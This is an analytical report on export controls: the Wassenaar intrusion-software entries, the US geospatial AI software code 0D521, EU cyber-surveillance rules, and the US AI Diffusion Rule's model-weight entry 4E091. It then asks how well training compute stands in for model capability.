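| Tools covered | For "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
| Software updates | No exclusion | Excluded if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update and it does not install intrusion software |
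| Know-how | All technology required for development | The same, except for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |

"Communication with" intrusion software could describe a defender's program that exchanges data with malware to study it. "Command and control" means directing the infected machines, which is the spyware operator's job. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure lets the Californian researcher explain the exploit to the browser's maker without a licence, because the maker is responsible for fixing the flaw.

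The United States adopted the entries in October 2021, almost eight years after the first agreement, and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The official summary, reproduced in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 21, 2021* (2021), gives national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports that BIS then delayed the rule from January to 7 March 2022. BIS revised ACE again that May in response to comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

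Under ACE an exporter can send a listed item to most countries without applying for a licence, unless one of these conditions rules it out:

1. The destination is under a broad embargo, as Iran and North Korea are.
2. The buyer is a government body in one of the country groups that BIS treats as a security concern.
3. The buyer is a private organisation in a smaller set of those countries, including China and Russia. There are exceptions for some buyers, such as banks, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, and for reporting flaws.
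4. The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

An American company can sell its penetration testing kit to a French bank without a licence but must apply for one before selling it to a Chinese ministry.

Lawyers disagreed about how useful the exception was. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* (2021) noted that it allowed exports to many destinations but added considerable complexity for security companies. Both predate the May 2022 revision. A small firm without an export lawyer still has to work out who the buyer is and what the buyer plans to do, even when no licence is needed.

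Even so, there is a good case that the entries became workable. Researchers can report flaws across borders, ordinary sales among allies go through, and governments have used the entries against the companies they meant to control. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence that had let Hacking Team sell outside the EU, so the company had to apply for a licence for each sale. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

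The changes that helped most concern the recipient of the information, the owner's consent and the nationality of the buyer. Describing the software better helped little. Even a workable entry only gives a government the chance to refuse an export. Israel, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies its list, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that were later accused of using it against journalists.

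### The search for "emerging" AI

In August 2018, while the United States was still working out how to adopt the intrusion entries, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which directed the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. This gave BIS a similar but much larger problem, and Congress did not define "emerging."

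In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, which listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, and asked the public how to define an emerging technology. The 11 examples in the AI category included neural networks, computer vision, expert systems, natural language processing "(e.g., machine translation)", planning "(e.g., scheduling, game playing)" and "AI cloud technologies". A control list that used these terms would have covered chess programs and airline timetabling software. BIS presented the categories only as areas to search for emerging technologies, but many companies feared that it would control entire categories.

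More than 230 comments followed, which Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson surveyed in *Defining "Emerging Technologies"*. Amazon objected that AI and four of the other categories were "ubiquitous" products of decades of work. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2019) pointed to another group's comment that companies had used expert systems for almost 40 years and that natural language processing dated back to the 1950s. FreightWaves' *BIS urged to 'narrowly target' emerging tech* reported that a software industry group complained of "exceptionally broad categories".

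In their comments, the manufacturer United Technologies and a group representing car makers proposed controlling only technology "required" for specific, identifiable weapons or intelligence tools. Microsoft preferred to restrict particular uses and users instead of technologies.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubted that any definition of AI software would work. Its director at the time, Matheny (2019), wrote in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* that software is easy to steal or transfer illicitly and hard to define precisely in law. He thought it impractical to list all the algorithms, model designs, weights and datasets involved in AI development. He also wrote that a vague entry would lead conscientious researchers to share too little while brazen ones exploited the ambiguity. He allowed for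 rare exceptions, such as products made for police and intelligence agencies, and biometric tools that governments can use for mass surveillance.

Matheny proposed controlling chip-making equipment, which few companies make and which can't be copied like software. He advised against controls on AI chips because they would encourage other countries to make their own. BIS restricted both the equipment and the chips in October 2022.

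Lichtenbaum and colleagues expected a proposed rule around the end of summer 2019. BIS added narrow items one at a time, such as 2D352 (DNA synthesis software) in 2021, rather than turning the broad AI categories into entries. In 2022 it stopped sorting new items into emerging and foundational ones, so it never had to define "emerging."

### The entry for satellite image software

Only one entry for AI software followed soon after the search began. It appeared on 6 January 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gave it a temporary code, 0D521, outside the emerging-technology process. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) called it the first dual-use control explicitly on a kind of AI software, and the firm suspected that BIS chose a temporary code so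 that the control could start at once.

The heading covers geospatial imagery software specially designed for training a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network", the standard design for recognising images at the time. This kind of network slides small filters across a picture to pick out edges, then shapes and eventually whole objects. An analyst might mark trucks in a set of satellite photographs as positive samples and sheds and rocks as negative ones, and the software would train a network to find trucks in new photographs.

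To need a licence, the software also had to meet four conditions, all of them at once. Each left an easy way out.

| Condition | Software outside it |
|---|---|
| "Provides a graphical user interface" for marking objects in the images | The same program operated by typed commands |
| Reduces differences between positive samples by "scale, color, and rotational normalization" | A program that trains on copies of each truck at many angles, without turning them all to the same one |
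| Trains the network to detect the object from the samples | A program that only runs a network somebody else has trained |
| Finds objects "by matching the rotational pattern" of the samples | A detector that recognises trucks without comparing rotational patterns |

The conditions are so specific that they seem to describe one product. According to Akin Gump, officials usually find items for these temporary codes when a company asks them to classify something it wants to export, which supports that reading. A developer who had read the entry could have avoided the control by removing the graphical interface in an afternoon. BIS also left out the technology behind the software and any service based on it, so an American company could still have analysed a foreign customer's images itself.

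The entry was narrow but unclear. BIS didn't define "geospatial", and Akin Gump wondered whether it included the laser scans that cars make of their surroundings, footage from rooftop security cameras or a panoramic phone video. SPIE, an international optics society, raised the same concern for companies that make road maps and self-driving cars in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*. It also said that progress outside the Wassenaar group might already exceed the entry's parameters.

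The control was strict for the software it covered. That software needed a licence for export to every country except Canada, and the deemed export rule applied to its source code. Akin Gump pointed out that a company could need a licence to show a foreign employee on a work visa code that the employee had written.

Temporary codes last a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may extend them twice if it has proposed the control to the relevant international group, and after that only if a senior official finds that a further extension is in the national interest. The United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar members in 2020, but the pandemic kept them from meeting formally that year and cut short their discussions in 2021. BIS therefore extended the code each January, the second time with its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

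That extension ran until 6 January 2023, when the software was to become EAR99, the category for items that no entry covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still contained the entry in 2025, with the 2023 date beside it. The June 2026 copy in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* also contained it and shows no amendment after January 2022. The table keeps other entries past their dates too, including a special epoxy whose date passed in 2016. Since any further extension had to appear in the Federal Register, the control has almost certainly lapsed.

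### Cyber-surveillance in the EU

The EU tried to avoid both the breadth of the intrusion entries and the narrowness of 0D521 by combining a general description with a test of the buyer's intentions. In 2016 the European Commission proposed an EU list of surveillance equipment and a broad licence requirement for goods linked to human rights abuses. Several governments thought this went too far, and the regulation that took effect in September 2021 contained a more limited version.

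Article 2 of the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these items, including the intrusion tools and equipment for intercepting phone calls, are already in Annex I and need a licence like any other listed item.

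Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if national authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may extend this duty to exporters that only suspect such a purpose, as they may with other end-use controls.

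Each part of the definition leaves something out. The regulation's preamble generally excludes items used for purely commercial purposes, such as billing, marketing and network security. This exempts telephone companies, whose equipment has to inspect traffic to bill for it. But a government can also use equipment that sorts internet traffic by content to find dissidents, and if the manufacturer designed it for network management, the human rights test in Article 5 does not apply.

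The Commission published guidelines on these terms in October 2024, three years after the regulation took effect. It interpreted "specially designed" to mean developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if the product could have other uses. Surveillance is covert if the people affected don't know the item is present or what it is doing. Face recognition software doesn't automatically qualify, because many customers use it to unlock phones or check passports, but a product for searching stored video might.

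Face recognition was one of the reasons for the reform. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now called Idemia, had sold a face recognition system to the Shanghai police in 2015, when the sale needed no EU licence. It is still uncertain whether such a sale would need one. The exporter could argue that it had designed the system to identify suspects openly, and the authorities would have to show that covert surveillance was its main purpose.

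There is little public evidence of how often governments have used Article 5. Governments notify companies individually, and the Commission's annual reports cover only totals and categories of licence applications. The Commission can publish a notice that an item needs a licence for given destinations, but only if all 27 member states agree. Otherwise each country's authorities decide for their own exporters.

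### What "specially designed" decides

The Wassenaar, American and EU texts all use the phrase "specially designed", but not with the same meaning. The Wassenaar lists use it throughout without defining it. Since 2013, US rules have counted software as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function described in the control list entry, unless, for example, it is equivalent to software already used in uncontrolled products. The EU guidelines are based on the main purpose of the design.

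None of these readings separates attackers from defenders. A penetration testing kit is specially designed to generate and deliver exploits, whether a bank or a spy agency buys it, so the entry covers it unless an exclusion removes it. Software with many uses can fall outside the entry because its maker can usually point to an ordinary purpose. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* describes the drafter's task as finding language broad enough to cover a product and its variants but specific enough to exclude everything else. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in their study of the history of the intrusion entries, still listed rigorous definition among the entries' unsolved problems.

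The phrase excludes the AI products that governments now worry about most. A general-purpose model that can write working exploits is probably outside the intrusion entries under any of the three readings, because its developer designed it to write all kinds of text and code. Testing the model's hacking ability would reveal the danger, but coverage doesn't depend on test results. If a company trained the same model further on exploit code and sold it for breaking into networks, that product would have the purpose that the entries describe, even if it were no better at hacking than the original.

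## How did the United States define controlled model weights?

A general-purpose model cannot be classified by its purpose. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote Entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), regardless of what their developers designed them for.

The entry was a small part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly rationed AI chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 allies could buy the chips almost freely, countries under a US arms embargo could buy none, and most other countries had quotas. The law firm calls the restrictions on weights the first of their kind.

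### Who needed a licence

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country and presumed it would refuse one for any destination outside the 18 allies. The bureau argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. Weights are easy to copy, so nobody could get them back after a leak.

A licence exception removed much of the burden. It let companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies receive weights anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, provided they took specified security measures. An American developer could therefore store its model in an American company's data centre in Brazil, but it needed a licence to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank.

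BIS also waived the deemed export rule for people employed by companies from the United States and the 18 allies. An engineer from China at one of these companies could work on the weights in a Californian laboratory without a licence, but might need one to see a controlled chip design.

The control also applied to foreign models. If a French company trained a model in France on Nvidia servers covered by 4A090, using 10²⁶ operations or more, the weights fell under US rules. Poland was not among the 18 allies, so the company would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Polish customer, and BIS would probably have refused.

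BIS warned cloud companies instead of giving them a new licence duty. It told them to treat a request to train a model above the threshold as a red flag if the customer had a parent company outside the allied group. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to.

These rules did not limit the use of a model over the internet. The Polish customer could still pay the French company for the model's answers, because BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored while still letting people use the model's abilities.

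### Counting the operations

The technical notes to 4E091 explain the count with a very simple network, a single layer in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has N weights, then for each piece of training data:

1. Calculating an answer takes N multiply-accumulate steps, or 2N operations.
2. Working out how to adjust the weights takes twice as many, or 4N operations.
3. The total is 6N.

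Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. The same formula gives a good estimate for a large language model if D is the number of tokens in the training text and N is the number of weights used to process each token.

Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

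Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours if the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, this costs about $140 million.

Operations count equally whatever their bit length, unlike in the formula for total processing performance (TPP). All training counts, including the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, but collecting and cleaning the data does not. A company that bought a closed-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and added 1.5 × 10²⁵ of its own would have crossed the threshold.

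### Models that learn from other models

Developers often have a strong model write training material for a smaller one, which can then gain much of the strong model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Counting only the smaller model's training operations would not reflect this, so BIS added a rule. If more than 10 per cent of those operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations spent training it too.

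Suppose a developer trains a large closed-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it to write a fifth of the training data for a small model, which takes only 10²⁴ operations to train. The small model's total then includes the large model's operations and exceeds 2 × 10²⁶, so its weights need a licence even if they fit on a laptop. If the large model had written 9 per cent of the data, the small model's total would have stayed at 10²⁴.

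When several closed-weight models supplied the data, BIS counted only the one with the most training. BIS also told developers not to count any operation twice, so if two models that learned from the same predecessor both helped train a third, the predecessor's training counted only once.

The rule closed an obvious gap, but like the rest of the count, it depended on records that only the developer had. Anyone with the file can see how many weights a model has, but the file does not record how much data its developer used or where the data came from. Engineers can test a chip to measure its speed, but from a set of weights alone they could only guess whether 4E091 covered it.

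### The exclusion for open weights

BIS excluded any model with published weights. It explained that small companies and independent researchers depended on these models for work such as translation software and safety research, and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It also believed that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed-weight ones, and knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

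Because of the exclusion, a developer needed a licence to sell its weights to one carefully chosen bank in Warsaw, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese army. BIS could hardly have avoided this without controlling publication itself, since US export rules generally don't cover published information.

Anyone who trained an open-weight model further and kept the result private was also exempt up to a limit. The entry set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or a quarter of the number used for the other exclusion, whichever was higher. BIS's accompanying explanation gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry is the binding text. The allowance would not have mattered much in early 2025, because even with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations added, Llama 3.1 would have reached only 6.3 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

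### The moving line

BIS also excluded closed-weight models that were no more capable than those anyone could download, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than a free one. This exclusion was the only part of the entry that referred to ability, and BIS still expressed ability as a number of operations.

The threshold was the number of training operations needed to match the most advanced open-weight model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", using the most efficient published methods. A closed-weight model trained with fewer operations was not controlled. An exporter could rely on any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise it had to ask BIS for a classification.

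The effective threshold could therefore change without any amendment to the rule. Suppose a Chinese company released the best open-weight model, and the agencies decided that matching it would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An American developer with a closed-weight model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations could then sell the weights to the Brazilian bank without a licence. The allowance for further training of open-weight models would also rise, to 7.5 × 10²⁵.

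BIS specified that the threshold should not fall when training methods improved. Otherwise, a paper describing a better training method could have put a model back under control after its weights had been sold in several countries.

The exclusion had a weakness already visible when BIS published it. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released V3 and described its methods. V3 matched leading closed-weight models using only about a thirtieth of the threshold's training compute. Because the rule relied on the most efficient published method, an open-weight model as good as V3 could not raise the threshold above 10²⁶ operations. An American company that had used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model no better than V3 would still have needed a licence to export it, even though any buyer could download V3 for free.

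The explanation describes the exclusion as covering models "less powerful" than the best open-weight one, but the entry excluded models that had taken less training. These measures can give different results when one developer is much more efficient than another. A small model trained on a frontier model's output, like the one that fits on a laptop, could have needed a licence even if it was weaker than many open-weight models.

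### Who would have been covered

Very few companies had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations by early 2025. Some training compute figures are rough outside estimates because most developers of closed-weight models no longer disclose them.

| Model | Release | Operations | Under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | No, too few operations |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No, open-weight and too few operations |
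| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No, open-weight and too few operations |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | several times 10²⁶ (estimate) | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | undisclosed, probably above 10²⁶ | Probably |

The entry may not have covered any commercially available model when it took effect on 13 January 2025. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, and by then it covered perhaps two or three models, all American. Their developers would have needed a licence only to send the weights to a company from outside the allied group, which none of them wanted to do. As intended, the entry would have become more important as training runs grew.

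### Why BIS chose a number

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", citing research which found that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation. It described a general consensus that more computation improves performance "given a fixed model architecture". This qualification matters because developers rarely keep the architecture fixed from one model to the next.

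A numerical threshold also lets developers know before training whether a model will be on the list, because they set what BIS called a "compute budget" in advance. Under a definition based on tests, they would not know until they had paid for training. BIS did not present the number as permanent and promised to consider better measures of ability as they became available.

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used for reporting. It chose this level partly because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. It also did so because government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS was therefore trying to control models before they spread, which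 would have been difficult with a list based on proven abilities.

Most of the public objections concerned the chip quotas. Nvidia called the rule misguided on the day BIS announced it, and the European Commission complained that it restricted chip sales to some EU members. Companies and allied governments kept up the pressure until the Trump administration dropped the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Opponents of the weight control objected mainly to its reach. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, described the control as an attempt to police "mathematical weights stored on servers across the globe".

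That objection is fair for foreign models. BIS had no obvious way to learn how many operations a French company had used, and the company had a strong incentive to report a figure below the threshold. The objection is less convincing for American developers, who are few and easy to find.

### Eighteen months on the books, unenforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply and while the comment period was still open, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department promised a replacement "in the future", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). 4E091 stayed on the list because a press release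 cannot repeal a regulation.

The rule had also moved the older licence requirement for chips bound for Chinese-owned companies to a different section of the regulations, and some exporters asked whether that requirement had been suspended too. BIS clarified in 2026 that it still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). In the meantime, companies had to judge the risk themselves, Pillsbury noted. A developer that sent controlled weights to Brazil in 2025 would have broken a rule still legally in effect, with only the department's current policy to protect it.

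Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the department should have reported the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to overturn it.

The GAO's decision of 12 May, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), found that Congress had nothing to review yet in the announced plan to repeal the rule. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, because it applied to every exporter, had future effect, and suspended the licensing duties for weights and chips.

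Commerce had argued that the announcement only described how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that it was not final under a test a federal appeals court applied in 2018. The GAO answered that the court's test governs when a private party can sue an agency, not Congress's right to review a rule. The order was also as final as it could be, since the department had asked for no comments and had no steps left to complete.

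The decision allowed Congress to try to restore enforcement, but a resolution would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and a procedural finding was unlikely to secure either.

The repeal took longer than the announcement had suggested. The government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 listed only "portions" of the rule for rescission, and BIS sent a text to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation. The final version came out on 19 November 2026 as part of the rule on remote access, in which BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". BIS deleted 4E091, along with the provision covering foreign models, the red flag for cloud companies and the definition of "model weights", Gayed reports. It kept a few chip provisions, including the worldwide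 reach of American rules over foreign-made AI chips.

### What governs weights now

No entry on the US control list specifically covers the weights of general-purpose models. Closed weights are still subject to US export rules, like most other American software and technology, but they are presumably classified as EAR99, so most exports need no licence. Published weights are outside the rules.

An American developer that wants to send its weights abroad still has to check several things:

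- **The country.** Iran and North Korea, for example, are under broad embargoes.
- **The buyer.** BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence even for ordinary goods. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.AI, has been on it since January 2025.
- **The use.** A licence is necessary if the developer knows that the weights are meant for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military intelligence in certain countries, including China.
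- **The model's purpose.** A model specially designed for a listed use, such as generating intrusion software, could fall under the entry for that use.

When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it issued a policy statement on training AI models, but the statement was about the chips used for training, so it did not replace 4E091.

An American company would therefore not normally need a licence to sell a frontier model's weights to an online shop in Shanghai, although it would need one to send the shop a single H100 chip. Developers avoid sending their weights abroad mainly because the weights are commercially valuable. The government can still restrict an individual company by letter. It did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department treated named models themselves as controlled items and access to them as an export, a position that Mayer Brown (2026) called novel.

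## How well does training compute stand in for capability?

BIS set its threshold for model weights at 10²⁶ operations because it assumed that training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. The assumption works best for models trained with similar methods at about the same time. Methods have changed quickly, and some 2026 models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are far more capable than early 2025 models trained with more.

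### The case for counting operations

Researchers track pretraining, the first stage of training, by the model's loss, which is its error when predicting text it has not seen. If a developer keeps the same method and increases weights, data and computation together, the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve. Models with a lower loss usually do better at practical tasks.

The longer record fits this pattern. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by observing that training compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This is weaker evidence because methods also improved over those years, and the trend alone cannot show how much of the gain came from compute.

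*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the practical advantages of training compute for a regulator. A developer can estimate it before training from the size of the model and the amount of data. It is a single number, and it does not go out of date the way a test does once every model passes it. A cloud provider can check how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code. Training compute is also harder to design around than a chip threshold. Nvidia could slow a chip's links and keep its arithmetic speed, but a developer who uses the same method with fewer operations gets a weaker model.

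They called training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with ability and ability with danger, but none of these links is exact. They wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter to pick out models for notification and testing. Regulators would then use the test results to decide which safety measures a developer had to take. They also argued that cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties.

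Entry 4E091 did the opposite, because the licence requirement depended on the number of operations and nobody had to test the model first.

### Fewer operations every year

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training compute threshold works only if models below it are not dangerous. Better methods undermine that condition because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

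The effect predates language models. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a program to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. Efficiency therefore improved by about 1.7 times a year.

Language models have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate in four steps:

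1. They placed 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests.
2. They compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, where the developer had used the same method at different sizes. Ten times as many operations added about 0.39 points.
3. They subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of leading models. What remained was a gain of 0.297 points a year from better methods.
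4. They converted that gain back into operations. With k = 0.168, the number of points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, the yearly factor is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

If a given ability takes 10²⁶ operations this year, it takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. This estimate is rough because k varies widely between the three families. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also calculated the rate for the models with the most efficient methods, whether or not they were the most capable, and got a factor of about 9.

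| Yearly gain | Operations after one year | Operations after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 6 (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 (most efficient methods) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 (top of the range) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

On the central estimate, a training run that costs $140 million at $2 per chip-hour costs about $4 million two years later. A Chinese company could then carry it out in about three and a half months on 757 rented H100s, just below the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

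Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, these operation counts include the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

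If 4E091 had still been in force, Anthropic could probably have exported the weights of most of these models without a licence, unless the rule on data written by other models had pushed their training compute over the threshold. The company's strongest models may have used more compute than that.

### What the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining. In 2024 the later stages usually took about 1 per cent as many operations as pretraining, and the largest share they knew of for a language model was about 14 per cent. But developers now get much of a model's ability from computation other than pretraining.

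In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The gap is 0.74 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, and by their formula a developer would need about 80 times as many operations to close it with extra computation alone. Yet a count that included only pretraining operations could be nearly the same for both models.

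**Synthetic data.** Models now generate much of the text and many of the exercises used to train other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the generating model has ten times as many weights as the model being trained, generating each token takes more than three times as much compute as training on it. Developers also discard poor material. If they keep one token in five, a rule that counts both generation and training gives a total nearly 18 times as high as a rule that counts only training.

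**Distillation.** A small model can also learn to imitate a stronger one, a gap that BIS tried to close in 4E091. But a developer whose model learns from a competitor's over the internet cannot add the stronger model's operations to its own count, because only the competitor knows the figure. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because this hidden computation would have distorted it. A developer with a stronger model to learn from may therefore need less compute to catch up than their sixfold rate implies.

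A finished model often does better if it uses more computation while it runs, for example by writing out long reasoning before it answers or by trying several solutions and keeping the best. This changes neither the training compute nor the weights, so a buyer with thousands of chips can get more out of the same model than a buyer with ten. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that none creates a duty based on the computation used while a model runs. It still treats the thresholds as a useful first screen.

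*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and run-time computation have become more important. Drafters have responded by counting more than pretraining. The definition in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, includes reinforcement learning (published by the California Department of Technology). Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, also includes synthetic data generation.

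| Operations | Heim and Koessler's proposal | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Recital 111 | 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Left out | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Writing synthetic data | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted if one model supplied more than 10 per cent |
| Training the teacher | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counted in the same case, if its weights were unpublished |
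| Running the finished model | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The same model can therefore have three or four correct totals. A wide count also relies more on the developer's records, because a cloud provider that sees only chips and hours cannot tell generating synthetic data from ordinary use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that all three jurisdictions it compared, including the EU and the United States, rely on developers' self-reported figures.

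### Which models are above the line?

Epoch AI, an outside research group, keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The list runs to about the middle of 2025 and has 33 models, plus another 22 that the group could not confidently rule out.

Only two of the 33 models have training compute estimates above 10²⁶ operations. xAI's Grok 3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶, which Epoch AI rates as high-precision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI labels that figure speculative, and the true value could lie between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Nine of the 33 models have high-precision estimates.

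Epoch AI often inferred the number of training operations from test scores when a developer disclosed too little. When it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so with an average error the true figure could be above or below 10²⁶. Epoch's notes on Claude Opus 4 group GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a next-generation model, which suggests that the true figure is higher. These estimates cannot be used to test whether compute predicts capability because they rely on the assumption that it does.

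Estimates based on hardware have a different weakness, since they depend on guesses about how a company trained its model. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, wrote that he had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming that the company trained them with 8-bit numbers. After Kaplan's article he guessed that it had used half as much hardware and 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so the two changes cut the total to about 7.5 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. A licensing officer would have to make similar guesses about a foreign model.

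### Lowering the threshold

BIS could lower its threshold as methods improve, but this would bring outdated models under control. If it had divided its 2025 threshold by six each January, the threshold would be 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in January 2027. DeepSeek trained V3 on 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations with the methods of 2024, and later models have long since surpassed it. A company that had built a similar model and kept the weights private would now need a licence to export it. The company would also have to check its whole catalogue every January, including models that foreign customers already had. BIS could exempt models trained before a certain date, but exporters would then have to prove when the training took place.

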